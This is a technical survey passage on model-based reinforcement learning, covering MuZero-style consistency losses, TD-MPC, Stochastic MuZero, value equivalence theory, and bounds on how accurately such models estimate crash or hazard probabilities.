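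EfficientZero reached a median of 109.0% and a mean of 194.3%. Besides the consistency loss, it predicts sums of rewards instead of single rewards and corrects value targets that come from old policies. Of the three changes, the consistency loss mattered most, and removing it lowered the median to 34.0% and the mean to 88.1%.

Ye and colleagues also tried to turn latent vectors back into screen images, using a separate decoder with the trained networks frozen. The decoder could reconstruct the present observation whether or not the model had been trained with the consistency loss. It could reconstruct images from predicted vectors only if the model had been trained with the loss, and otherwise failed even one step ahead. They attribute this failure to a shift between the vectors that the encoder produces and those that the dynamics function produces. The predicted vectors might still have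 contained the information in a form that the decoder couldn't use. Even so, a safety monitor that relies on a crash classifier trained on encoded images might fail on predicted vectors for the same reason.

Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, brought the approach to robots with continuous movements, where a tree search over separate actions quickly becomes impractical. Their agent, TD-MPC, samples 512 sequences of five actions and scores each one by its predicted rewards plus the value at the end. It then samples again near the best 64 sequences, and after six rounds it carries out only the first action. For one transition from s to s′ with action a and reward r, its model minimises

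c₁( R(z, a) − r )² + c₂( Q(z, a) − y )² + c₃‖ d(z, a) − h̄(s′) ‖².

R predicts the reward and Q predicts the value, with a target y equal to r plus the discounted value of the next state. The dynamics function is d, and h̄ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. In tests on 15 simulated control tasks, the agent did worse without the last term, which trains the model to predict the latent vector. Replacing that term with a loss for reconstructing the state gave some improvement over using neither, but the results were less consistent than with latent prediction.

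The table shows which predictions enter the loss of each model. None of them includes the next observation itself.

| System | Reward | Value | Policy | Next latent vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictron | no | yes | no | no |
| Value Prediction Network | yes | yes | no | no |
| MuZero | yes | yes | yes | no |
| EfficientZero | yes, as sums | yes | yes | yes |
| TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 | yes | yes | no | yes |

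### What the consistency loss makes the model predict

With a fixed encoder, the squared error in TD-MPC's last term is smallest when d(z, a) equals the probability-weighted average of the next latent vectors. Suppose one number in the latent vector is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise. In the three-outcome example, the best prediction for that number is 0.1, the crash probability. The consistency loss can therefore make the model fit a property it would otherwise leave unfitted, as a crash feature does in value-aware learning.

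But this only works if the encoder keeps the information. The consistency loss doesn't penalize an encoder for giving a crash and a harmless stop the same vector. It would even be zero if the encoder mapped every observation to the same vector. The reward and value terms rule out that extreme, since a constant vector can't predict different rewards, so they still strongly influence what the latent vector contains.

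An experiment by Hansen and colleagues suggests that the dynamics also stay tied to the task. They trained TD-MPC to make simulated bodies walk, then retrained it to make them run. Keeping the old encoder fixed barely affected how fast it learned, but keeping both the encoder and the dynamics function fixed slowed learning substantially. The body's physics was the same in both tasks, so a general model of it should have carried over. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the dynamics function encodes more task-specific behaviour than the encoder does. Part of the difference may come from the data, because a walking body seldom visits the states that a running one does.

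### Chance events and Stochastic MuZero

MuZero has another difficulty when outcomes are random, which affects the fitted value itself. Training encodes only the first observation, so the model must predict later values from the actions alone. But in the recorded data, the agent chose its later actions after seeing what had happened. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) showed that planning with such a model can be biased.

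Suppose an obstacle appears with probability 0.1 after a vehicle drives on. The recorded driver always brakes for an obstacle, and also brakes 10% of the time when there is none. When there is an obstacle, braking avoids a crash half the time, and not braking always causes one. In the recordings, 26% of the "drive on, then brake" sequences end in a crash, because most of them involve an obstacle. None of the "drive on, then keep going" sequences do, because the driver never kept going when there was an obstacle. A model that learns these averages therefore makes braking look more dangerous than not braking, but always braking would lead to a crash 5% of the time, compared with 10% for never braking.

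MuZero nevertheless did surprisingly well in the random environments of the 2020 study. According to the study's analysis of the search trees, this is partly because the predicted policy steers the search away from some misleading branches. Replanning after every observation also helps, since the vehicle sees the obstacle before it has to brake. A safety estimate for a whole sequence of actions would not benefit from these later observations.

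In *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022) describe Stochastic MuZero, which models chance directly by dividing each step into two parts. The model first predicts an "afterstate", the situation after the action but before any chance event. It then predicts probabilities for a set of chance outcomes, and a dynamics function computes the next latent vector for each outcome. As *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) explains, the model represents the outcomes with learned codes, so nobody has to list them in advance. The system matched or exceeded the best earlier programs at backgammon and the number puzzle 2048, and played Go as well as the original MuZero.

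A model of this kind contains outcome probabilities, which makes it a better starting point for estimating risk, but its codes need not correspond to events a person would name. If a crash and a harmless stop have the same consequences for reward, value and policy, training does little to give them different codes. In 2025, Voelcker and colleagues analysed a separate statistical bias that arises in MuZero's loss when the model is stochastic.

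### The line in 2025 and 2026

Current systems keep the consistency loss and apply the approach to more tasks. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, made TD-MPC stable enough to learn 104 control tasks with one set of hyperparameters, and trained a single 317-million-parameter network on 80 tasks. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its successor, Newt, which uses one model for hundreds of tasks and takes language instructions. Among tree-search systems, *EfficientZero V2* (2024) added support for continuous actions and, with limited data, outperformed DreamerV3, a leading agent that learns by reconstructing observations. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) extends EfficientZero V2 to many humanoid control tasks at once.

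Other work changes the form of the model. *TransZero* (2025) replaces the step-by-step dynamics function with a transformer that expands whole branches of the tree in parallel, which makes planning up to 11 times faster in two simple environments. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) presents COMET, which divides the latent vector into separate slots for objects and is trained to predict the next state as well as reward, policy and value. The slots might make it easier to find the part of a latent vector that represents, say, an obstacle, though COMET is meant to improve planning.

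Training one model on many tasks should also make it fit a wider range of properties, because each task adds its own reward and value. This brings the newest systems closer to the Predictron, with its 280 value functions. But the tasks are still goals that developers want robots to achieve, and a model can learn a hundred of them without any reward that distinguishes a crash from an ordinary failure.

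Evidence on how well these models capture physics is limited. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) compared TD-MPC2's latent vectors with a pendulum simulator and found that the vectors followed the simulator's trajectories under some conditions, most consistently ten steps ahead. It suggested that the consistency loss may be the reason, but did not test a different kind of model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that TD-MPC2's reward is a poor guide to the accuracy of its latent predictions, so developers who want to rely on those predictions have to measure their accuracy separately.

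## The value-equivalence principle and proper value equivalence, 2020 to 2021

MuZero and its relatives scored highly with models that did not have to predict the next observation, but no theory described which models would satisfy their training objectives. Grimm and colleagues at the University of Michigan and DeepMind supplied one in 2020. Their theory defines the set of models that give a planner the same results as the real environment, and describes how this set shrinks as the planner uses more policies and functions.

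In this theory a model is a reward function together with a transition model. Choose a set of policies Π and a set of functions V. Write T_π for the Bellman operator of the real environment and T̂_π for the operator computed from the model. The model is value equivalent to the environment for Π and V if

T̂_π v = T_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in V.

Grimm and colleagues learn such a model by minimising the difference between the two sides, summed over the chosen policies and functions, whereas VAML considers only the function for which the difference is largest.

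### How the set of equivalent models shrinks

Each policy added to Π or function added to V imposes further conditions, so the set of equivalent models can shrink but never grow. The true model meets every condition, so it stays in the set if the model class contains it. Once Π contains all policies and V all functions, the set contains only the true model, or is empty if the model class doesn't contain it.

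Many additions change nothing, however, because a model that gets the average next value right for v₁ and v₂ also gets it right for any weighted sum of the two, such as 3v₁ − 2v₂. The set of all such sums is the span of the functions, and value equivalence on V extends to the whole span. In the three-outcome example, the crash probability therefore stayed undetermined however many multiples of (10, 5, 0) the algorithm fitted.

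The argument assumes that the model's rewards are correct. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a model overstates the immediate reward by 0.9 while understating the average of v by 1. The two errors cancel for v, but for 2v the update is 0.9 too low. If the rewards may be wrong, the weights in the sum must add up to 1, a restriction the group adopted in its 2022 paper.

Policies combine even more freely, because the weights can differ from state to state. Grimm and colleagues call the set of these combinations the pointwise span. A model that is right for "always brake" and "always swerve" is also right for a policy that brakes on wet roads and swerves on dry ones, and for any random mixture of the two actions. One constant policy per action is therefore enough to cover all policies.

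A single mixed policy constrains the model much less. Suppose braking leads to a crash with probability 0.05 and swerving with probability 0.3. A policy that brakes 80% of the time crashes with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1. A model in which braking crashes with probability 0.125 and swerving never does gives the same 0.1. This model is equivalent for this policy even if V contains every function, but it wrongly predicts that braking is more dangerous than swerving.

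For a finite environment with known rewards, Grimm and colleagues also bound the number of free dimensions that remain, meaning the number of independent quantities needed to specify one model in the set. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are (|S| − 1)|S||A| at first, because each list of next-state probabilities must sum to 1. If Π contains m policies and V contains k functions, and none of them lies in the span of the others (the pointwise span, for policies), at most

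|S| ( |S||A| − mk )

dimensions remain. With 10 states and 2 actions, the transition model has 9 × 10 × 2 = 180 free dimensions. Two policies and three functions leave at most 10 × (20 − 6) = 140, and two policies and ten functions leave none. With only one policy, even ten functions leave up to 100, because the product mk limits how much either set can achieve alone.

The bound is somewhat loose because it doesn't use the fact that probabilities sum to 1, which already fixes the average of any constant function. If no weighted sum of the three functions is constant, they leave at most 120 dimensions, and nine such functions are enough to determine the whole model. For the same reason, the reward value and the crash indicator were enough to fix three probabilities in the three-outcome example.

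An agent with one reward may never produce that many independent functions. In 2026, Letcher and colleagues studied how to recover an agent's internal model from its action values without assuming a full set of functions or one independent policy per action.

### A small example and the first experiments

Grimm and colleagues show the benefit of the principle in an environment with three states. Every move into state 1 earns a reward of 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions a and b. The model class cannot represent this environment exactly, because its models must give states 1 and 3 the same probability after each action.

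| Model | States 1, 2 and 3 after action a | States 1, 2 and 3 after action b | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

States 2 and 3 have the same value under every policy, since both lead straight to state 1. A planner therefore needs only the probability of state 1, and the value-equivalent model uses its single parameter per action to fit that probability. The model still can't reach 0.6, but 0.5 is enough for the planner to choose the right action. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing a is worth 7.06 from state 1, and always choosing b is worth 6.10.

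The same model predicts state 3 least accurately. The agent never enters that state after action a, but the maximum-likelihood model assigns it a probability of 0.3 and the value-equivalent model assigns it 0.5. If state 3 were dangerous in a way that the reward did not reflect, the model that plans better would also estimate the danger less accurately.

The experiments compared the two methods in three standard tests. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball (250 states). In Four Rooms, it walks through a small building to a square that gives a reward (68 states), and 10% of its moves go in a random direction. In Cart-pole, it balances a pole on a moving cart. For each test, the researchers collected a million transitions from a random policy, fitted models with each method, computed a policy from each model and ran it in the real environment.

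The experiments deliberately limited what the models could represent. In Catch and Four Rooms, each transition had to pass through a limited number of intermediate clusters. One table gave the probability of each cluster from each state, and another gave the probability of each next state from each cluster. With 10 clusters, Four Rooms needs 1,360 table entries per action instead of 4,624. In Cart-pole, the model was a neural network with layers restricted in a similar way. The rival method there minimised the squared error in the predicted next state.

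The researchers chose V in two ways. In one set of experiments, V contained the value functions of randomly generated policies in Catch and Four Rooms. Value equivalence beat maximum likelihood in every comparison the main paper reports for this choice, and its advantage was largest when the models were most limited. In the other set, V contained functions of the kind the agent used to represent values, such as indicators for groups of nearby states or randomly generated neural networks. Value equivalence mostly did better here too, sometimes by a wide margin.

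The value functions in the first set came from exact calculations in the true environment, which a learning agent could not perform, so the value-equivalent models had an advantage. The second set is better evidence for practical use, because an agent can always generate functions from its own network. All the experiments evaluated the models by the reward that the resulting policies earned, and none measured how well the models predicted a quantity outside V.

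### From one step to infinitely many

The 2020 theory required developers to choose the set of functions V. The planner might fail if V had too few functions, but covering every function required the model to describe the whole environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to choose V by comparing models over many steps.

Two models are order-k equivalent if applying each model's Bellman operator k times gives the same result for every chosen policy and function, even if the intermediate results differ. In one example, a vehicle alternates between a road and a level crossing, with no choice of action. It receives a reward of 1 when it leaves the road and 0 when it leaves the crossing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the road has a value of 5.26 and the crossing 4.74.

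In one model, the vehicle never moves. It earns 0.526 per step on the road and 0.474 per step on the crossing. After two steps from the road, the total is 0.526 + 0.9 × 0.526 = 1, the same as in reality, and in both cases the vehicle is where it started. The model is therefore order-2 equivalent for every function, although a single update gives different results. It also has the correct value for both places. But a vehicle that starts on the road reaches the crossing with probability 1 in reality and 0 in the model.

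This pair is the two-state case of the "ring" and "false ring" that Grimm and colleagues use in their proofs. If a model is order-k equivalent, it is also equivalent at every multiple of k, provided the updates never lead outside the set of functions. The set of acceptable models therefore grows or stays the same when the order rises from 2 to 4, for example.

As k goes to infinity, the choice of function stops mattering, because the updates converge to the policy's value function whatever the starting point. Only one condition per policy is left:

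v̂_π = v_π for every policy π in Π,

where v̂_π is the policy's value function in the model. This is proper value equivalence. An equivalent test needs a single update: T̂_π v_π = v_π. If the true value function passes through the model's Bellman operator unchanged, it must be the model's value function too, since each operator has only one such fixed point.

The test pairs each policy only with its own value function. Ordinary value equivalence on the same policies and value functions would use every pairing, including the braking policy with the swerving policy's value function. Because proper value equivalence imposes fewer conditions, many models usually satisfy it even when Π contains all policies.

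A planner can nevertheless use any of them, because an optimal deterministic policy in the model is also optimal in the environment. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Let π* be such a policy that is optimal in the environment, and let ρ be one that is optimal in the model. If ρ were not optimal in the environment, π* would have a higher value than ρ in some state. Both policies have the same values in the model as in the environment, so π* would also have a higher value than ρ in that state of the model. This contradicts the assumption that ρ is optimal in the model.

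The argument uses only deterministic policies, so Π needs no others. Leaving out even one can break the guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it. Checking them all directly is infeasible. The version of Four Rooms in the 2021 paper has 104 states and 4 actions, which gives about 4 × 10⁶² deterministic policies.

The guarantee also applies only to maximising the reward. Suppose an operator wants the highest reward among policies with a crash probability below 1%. The model ranks the policies correctly by value but may misidentify which ones meet the limit, as the crossing example shows.

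### What correct values leave undetermined

The 2021 paper proves that if the state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x, then a properly equivalent model may predict anything about y. To prove this, Grimm and colleagues keep the true rewards and the true predictions of x, but always set the next y to the same value. The Bellman update of v_π is still correct because v_π depends only on x. There is one such model for each possible value of y, and ordinary value equivalence for all functions rules out at least some of them.

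Their example of y is the background of an image, where this freedom is useful. But y could also record whether a cyclist is near the vehicle, in a task whose reward ignores cyclists. A model could then predict a cyclist at every step, or never predict one, and still be properly equivalent.

The condition on Π matters a great deal. Suppose each step has an independent 20% chance of a cyclist being nearby, and driving earns 1 per step while braking earns 0. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always drives is worth 10. A cautious policy that brakes whenever a cyclist is near is worth 8.2, starting from a step with no cyclist nearby. A model that never predicts a cyclist gives 10 for both. It correctly values every policy that ignores cyclists but overvalues the cautious policy, which a safety team would most want to evaluate.

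The cautious policy doesn't contradict the proposition, because its value depends on y even though the reward does not. If Π contained every deterministic policy, it would contain this one, and the model without cyclists would no longer qualify. Whether a variable is irrelevant therefore depends on which policies the developers considered.

Even with all deterministic policies in Π, a model can be wrong about random ones. Grimm and colleagues show this with three states in a row and two actions, L and R:

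- In state 1, L stays there and earns 1, while R leads to state 2.
- In state 2, L leads to state 1 and earns 1, while R leads to state 3.
- In state 3, L leads to state 2, while R stays there.

All other rewards are 0. The model is identical except that action R in state 2 leads to state 3 only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in state 2.

A deterministic policy that takes R in state 2 takes it on every visit, so once the agent is in state 2 or 3, it never reaches state 1 and never receives any reward. The policy's value is 0 in both states, so the value doesn't depend on which of the two the agent occupies. Policies that take L in state 2 never use the altered transition. The model therefore gives the right values for all eight deterministic policies.

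A policy that chooses L or R with equal probability is different. If the agent remains in state 2, it has another chance to choose L at the next step and earn a reward. If it moves to state 3, it must first come back. The model makes it stay in state 2 too often and so overstates the value. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Starting state | Value in the environment | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
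| 1 | 3.73 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 4.08 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 3.34 |

Ordinary value equivalence does not have this weakness. If it holds for a set of policies, it also holds for their mixtures, because for a fixed v the Bellman update for a mixture is the same mixture of the individual updates. But the value function of a mixed policy is generally not a mixture of the separate value functions, so a model that gives correct values for the deterministic policies can still give wrong values for a mixture of them. This matters because many agents, including MuZero during training, choose actions partly at random.

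Suppose state 3 is unsafe. When the agent takes R in state 2, it enters state 3 at the next step with probability 1 in the environment and 0.5 in the model. The model therefore gives the wrong one-step risk even for deterministic policies, although it gives the correct values for all of them.

In the 2021 experiments, the researchers found the same freedom in trained models. In Four Rooms, they trained 120 randomly initialised models for each of several orders between 1 and 60, and for proper value equivalence. They then listed each model's rewards and probabilities and plotted the lists in two dimensions. As the order increased, the trained models lay further apart, and a wider range of models produced good policies.

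Grimm and colleagues also picked one properly equivalent model at random and simulated 5,000 walks in it under the optimal policy. Many of the steps were diagonal, which the real environment does not allow. They note that the errors must balance out, because the values are still right. The routes were wrong, though, so counting how often the simulated walks crossed a given square would give a poor estimate of the real frequency.

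In another experiment, they limited the capacity of the models, as in 2020, and trained them on either deterministic or partly random policies. When capacity was low, the models trained on deterministic policies led to better plans. This fits the theory, since deterministic policies allow a larger set of acceptable models, which is more likely to include one that can be represented with limited capacity.

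Current methods are designed to use this freedom. *VPFlow* (2026) presents a planner that learns from recorded data how to reach goals. For a given goal, the planner's predicted latent vector only needs to have the same value as the real one, so it can lie anywhere on the same level set. If a state beside a cliff and a state on open ground have the same value for the goal, this requirement alone doesn't distinguish them.

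### The link to MuZero's loss

In 2020 the group had listed the Predictron, Value Prediction Networks and MuZero as likely instances of value equivalence. They suggested that MuZero performed best because it alone trained on both many policies and many functions, but called the mapping a conjecture. The 2021 paper derives a more precise connection for a simplified MuZero. This version has squared errors, no policy term, and a value target that relies on the network's own value estimate v instead of the search's. In the earlier notation, its loss for one starting state is

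loss = Σₖ [ ( uₜ₊ₖ − rᵏ )² + ( yₜ₊ₖ − vᵏ )² ], for k = 0, …, K.

The derivation has three steps. The first uses the fact that the average squared error is at least the square of the average error. A small loss therefore means the model's expected rewards and values are close to the expected targets at each of the K steps.

The second step accounts for MuZero training on its estimate v instead of the true value function v_π. At k = 0, the loss compares v with n observed rewards plus the discounted estimate that follows them. Updating by n steps shrinks the distance to v_π by a factor of γⁿ, so if v barely changes under this update, it must already be close to v_π.

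The third step combines the two errors by the triangle inequality and gives

C × average loss ≥ average of ( v_π − T̂_πᴷ v_π )²,

where both averages are over the states that the policy π visits. The right-hand side is a squared loss for proper value equivalence, and it is zero when the model has the correct value function for π. The proof assumes that the largest error in v is at most g times its root-mean-square error.

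The paper's formulas give C = a(a + K + 2), with a = γᴷ(g + γⁿ)/(1 − γⁿ), whenever a is at least 1. With MuZero's original Atari settings (γ = 0.997, n = 10 and K = 5) and g = 1, the most favourable case, a is about 66 and C is about 4,800. An average loss of 0.01 would then guarantee only a root-mean-square error below about 7. In a random environment, the loss also includes the noise in the targets, so even a perfect model has a loss above zero. The result explains what MuZero is trained to achieve, but it is too loose to certify that a trained model is accurate.

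It also covers only the policy that collected the data, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues extended the training to past policies. Their modified MuZero periodically stores its policy and value function, keeping 128 such pairs, and adds a loss that trains the model to also predict the stored value functions. Because the current policy chose the recorded actions, V-trace, a standard correction, adjusts the targets for each stored policy.

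They tested the change on 57 Atari games with 500 million frames of play, compared with 20 billion in the original work. The median score relative to humans rose, and a statistical test across the games favoured the modified version (p = 0.044). Averaged over three runs, it scored higher in 32 games, lower in 21 and the same in 4. The score rose from about 152,000 to 572,000 in Road Runner but fell from 79,000 to 54,000 in Wizard of Wor.

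Grimm and colleagues call the improvement small but significant, which seems right. The theory predicts that using more policies will help, but the extra loss also gives the network more to learn from on every transition, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The stored policies are all earlier versions of the same agent, trained on the same reward, so they would add little information about a policy with a different purpose.

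### Allowing for error

Trained models never match the environment exactly, so Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence* (2022), allow each k-step update to be wrong by up to ε in any state. They prove that if a model meets this tolerance on estimates of every policy's value function, each accurate to within δ, its optimal policy falls short of the best achievable value by at most 2(ε + 2γᵏδ)/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.9, k = 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, the limit is 0.56. The paper also gives a bound for any other set of functions V, which loosens as V gets further from the value functions. Adding functions to V brings it closer to them but makes it harder to keep ε small. In Four Rooms, Grimm and colleagues trained models of varying capacity on 1 to 19 random functions, and some of the smallest models planned better with fewer functions to match. A developer who adds a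 crash indicator to V may therefore get a worse planner if the model is too small to fit both the crash probability and the reward values.

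## How far accuracy for one property carries over to another

Grimm and colleagues proved that value equivalence extends to every weighted sum of the fitted functions, so the model also correctly predicts some properties it was not trained to predict. For other properties, a simple bound limits the error, but the bound depends on how close the model is to the true probabilities, which a value-aware loss does not measure.

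### The transfer bound

Take one state and one action, and suppose a model correctly predicts the averages of the functions f₁, …, fₖ. It then correctly predicts the average of any function of the form

g = c₀ + c₁f₁ + … + cₖfₖ.

The constant c₀ can take any value because the probabilities sum to 1 both in the model and in reality. For example, if states A and B were both worth 10 and a crash were worth 0, the crash probability would be 1 minus a tenth of the expected value, so a model with the right expected value would also have the right crash probability.

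If a property q does not have this form, its accuracy is not guaranteed, because probability can be moved between next states in a way that changes the average of q but none of the fitted averages. In the three-outcome example, where A, B and a crash are worth 10, 5 and 0, the move takes probability from B and splits it equally between A and the crash. If every next state starts with nonzero probability, a small enough move produces a valid model that matches every fitted average but gives the wrong average for q.

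That condition matters near the ends of the value scale. If the true expected value were 10, the vehicle would be certain to reach A, and any model with the right value would have a crash probability of 0. The crash probability cannot exceed 1 minus a tenth of the value, which is 0.3 for a value of 7 and 0.05 for a value of 9.5. A value close to its maximum therefore limits the crash probability, but in most tasks the value is below the maximum for many reasons besides crashes.

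To bound the error in q, subtract any g from it. The model's average of g is correct, so this leaves the error unchanged:

|Σ (p − p̂) q| = |Σ (p − p̂)(q − g)| ≤ Σ |p − p̂| · max |q − g|.

The sums run over the next states, and the inequality is Hölder's, as in the case for maximum likelihood. The best choice of g is the one with the smallest maximum gap from q. That gap is the distance from q to the span of the fitted functions and a constant, so

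error in q ≤ (L1 distance between model and truth) × (distance from q to the span).

In the example, q is the crash indicator (0, 0, 1), and the closest function in the span is 0.75 minus a tenth of the value. This function equals −0.25 at A, 0.25 at B and 0.75 at the crash, so it differs from q by 0.25 in every state. The no-crash model (0.4, 0.6, 0) has an L1 distance of 0.4 from the true probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which gives a bound of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The model with tripled crashes (0.7, 0, 0.3) has an L1 distance of 0.8, which gives a bound of 0.2. For both models, the bound equals the actual error in the crash probability.

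The distance depends on which functions the model fits:

| Fitted functions | Distance of the crash indicator from the span | Largest error at an L1 distance of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward value with a crash worth 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Reward value with a crash worth −100 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Reward value and crash indicator | 0 | 0 |

Fitting the ordinary reward value only halves the bound. In larger problems the bound is a worst case, and most models will have a smaller error. But these two numbers alone cannot give a tighter bound, because for small enough L1 distances some model that fits every function has an error exactly equal to the bound.

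The bound depends on the L1 distance between the true and learned distributions. Maximum likelihood reduces this distance indirectly, by reducing the KL divergence, but a value-aware loss can be zero at almost any L1 distance, up to the maximum of 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Calculating a useful bound therefore requires separate evidence about the model's probabilities, even when its values are known to be right.

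Real models also fit their functions imperfectly, which adds |c₁|e₁ + … + |cₖ|eₖ to the bound, where eᵢ is the error in the average of fᵢ. Large weights can therefore make a property unreliable even when it lies in the span. Suppose a second task is identical to the first except that a crash is worth −0.01 instead of 0. Because this penalty is so small, the crash indicator is 100 times the difference between the two value functions. An exact fit to both would give the exact crash probability, but an error of 0.001 in each average could shift the computed probability by 0.2.

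All of this assumes that the one-step averages are correct. Proper value equivalence does not guarantee even that, because errors in the rewards and in the transitions can cancel each other out.

### Reach probabilities over many steps

Averaging the crash indicator u₀ correctly gives only the risk of a crash at the next step. For longer horizons, the model must also correctly average the later functions in the first section's recursion, u₁, u₂ and so on, where uₖ is the probability of a crash within k steps.

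Suppose an action never causes an immediate crash but leads to an icy road with probability 0.2 and to a dry road otherwise. Half of the vehicles on ice crash at the next step, and none on the dry road do, so the true probability of a crash within two steps is 0.1. A model that always predicts ice gives 0.5, and one that never predicts it gives 0, even though both can predict the immediate crash risk correctly in every state. Both models fit u₀ but not u₁, which distinguishes ice from a dry road.

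Fitting u₀ is sometimes enough. If every state has the same crash risk of 0.1, then u₁ = 0.1 + 0.9u₀, so u₁ and all the later functions lie in the span of u₀ and a constant. But a planner has less to decide when the risk varies less between states.

When the fit is imperfect, the errors can accumulate. Let eₖ be the model's largest error, over all states, in the average of uₖ. At each step of the recursion the model adds a new error and averages the earlier ones, and averaging cannot make them larger. So

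error in the H-step reach probability ≤ e₀ + e₁ + … + e_{H−1}.

With errors of 0.001 per step, the total error is at most 0.1 after a hundred steps. Errors only count while the vehicle is still on the road, so if its trip lasts ten steps on average in the model, the total error is at most 0.01 for any horizon.

A bound on the L1 distance covers every uₖ at once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the overlap between the model's and the environment's distributions, meaning the probability they have in common. If the L1 distance is at most ε for every state, each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap, which is therefore at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ after t steps. *On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) proves the corresponding result for whole paths, which covers any event along the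 way. The error in an H-step reach probability is therefore at most

1 − (1 − ε/2)ᴴ.

For ε = 0.02, this is 0.096 after ten steps and 0.63 after a hundred. Adding the errors would give 0.1 and 1.

Lobel and Parr's proof that their bound is tight uses an example that closely resembles a missed crash. In one process, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, it has probability ε/2 at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. With ε = 0.02, the probability of entering the zero-reward state within a hundred steps is 0 in the first process and 0.63 in the second.

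The values differ much less when the discount is strong. With γ = 0.9 they are 10 and 9.17, a gap of 8%. With γ = 0.99 they are 100 and about 50, where the older bound, the simulation lemma, allows a gap of 99. With a short effective horizon, a model can therefore predict value almost correctly while being badly wrong about the risk of a long trip.

Some reach probabilities (the probabilities of eventually reaching a given state) are sensitive to very small errors in the transition probabilities. Su and Rosenblum (2013) measure this sensitivity with condition numbers in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*. A condition number is the change in a reach probability relative to a small change in the transition probabilities. Suppose a vehicle crashes with probability 0.001 at each step, arrives with probability 0.001, and otherwise drives on. Its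 probability of crashing before it arrives is 0.5. If the crash probability per step rises by 0.0001, that probability rises by about 0.024, which is about 240 times as much.

### The cost of fitting more properties

A developer could avoid the problem by making the model accurate for more properties. How much data this takes depends on whether the developer can list those properties in advance.

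Consider one state-action pair with 1,000 possible next states. A property is now any function of the next state with values between 0 and 1, and the aim is to estimate its average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of n independent samples misses by more than 0.05 to 2e^(−2n × 0.05²). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 740.

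For a thousand properties, the union bound adds up their separate chances of failure, so each can have only a thousandth of the total allowed. This replaces ln(2 / 0.05) with ln(2,000 / 0.05) and raises n to about 2,100. That is less than three times the n needed for one property, because the number of properties appears inside a logarithm.

Covering every possible property is far more expensive. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a short proof of a bound of the kind that Weissman and colleagues introduced in 2003:

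P(L1 distance ≥ ψ) ≤ (2^S − 2) e^(−nψ²/2),

where S is the number of next states. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. There are 2^S − 2 groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states, and the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each and adds up the chances of failure. To keep every property within 0.05, the L1 distance must be at most 0.1. With S = 1,000, that takes about 139,000 samples.

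| Properties to estimate within 0.05 | Sufficient samples |
|---|---|
| One, named in advance | 740 |
| A thousand, named in advance | 2,100 |
| A million, named in advance | 3,500 |
| All properties with values between 0 and 1 | 139,000 |

These figures are sufficient but not necessary. For a yes-or-no property with probability one half, about 380 samples are enough. If all 1,000 next states are equally likely, the L1 distance typically falls to 0.1 after about 64,000 samples. Both original figures are therefore about twice as high as necessary in these cases, so overestimation does not explain the gap between them.

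Each state-action pair needs its own samples, so the total data must grow roughly with the square of the number of states, as Petrik and Russell note. A developer who can list every cost and hazard in advance doesn't need most of this data, provided the model is large enough to represent them all.

An estimate with an error of 0.05 is useless for a crash whose probability is 0.001. Estimating that probability to within half its value takes about 15,000 samples by the usual normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives a figure of 7.4 million because it doesn't use the low variance of a rare event. Petrik and Russell suggest that Bernstein's inequality, which does use the variance, could probably tighten their bounds.

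### Properties chosen after seeing the data

The figure of 740 holds only if the developer chooses the property before collecting the samples. Suppose all 1,000 next states are equally likely and the developer draws 740 samples. About 477 of the states will not appear. If the developer then uses the same samples to estimate the probability of reaching any of those 477 states, the estimate will be 0, but the true probability is 0.477. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover this estimate because it applies to a group of states fixed before sampling, and the developer chose this group because it was missing from the samples.

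A planner can produce a similar property unintentionally. It computes a value function from a model, and the model's errors affect that function. If the planner then checks the function's average on the data used to fit the model, the samples are no longer independent of the function. This is why Farahmand's proof for iterative value-aware learning assumes a fresh dataset at each iteration.

Reach probabilities have the same difficulty. A developer can name the crash indicator u₀ in advance, but u₁ depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and the later functions depend on them even more. Listing the hazards before the data arrive therefore reduces the data needed to estimate one-step risk, but not automatically the data needed to estimate the risk of a whole trip.

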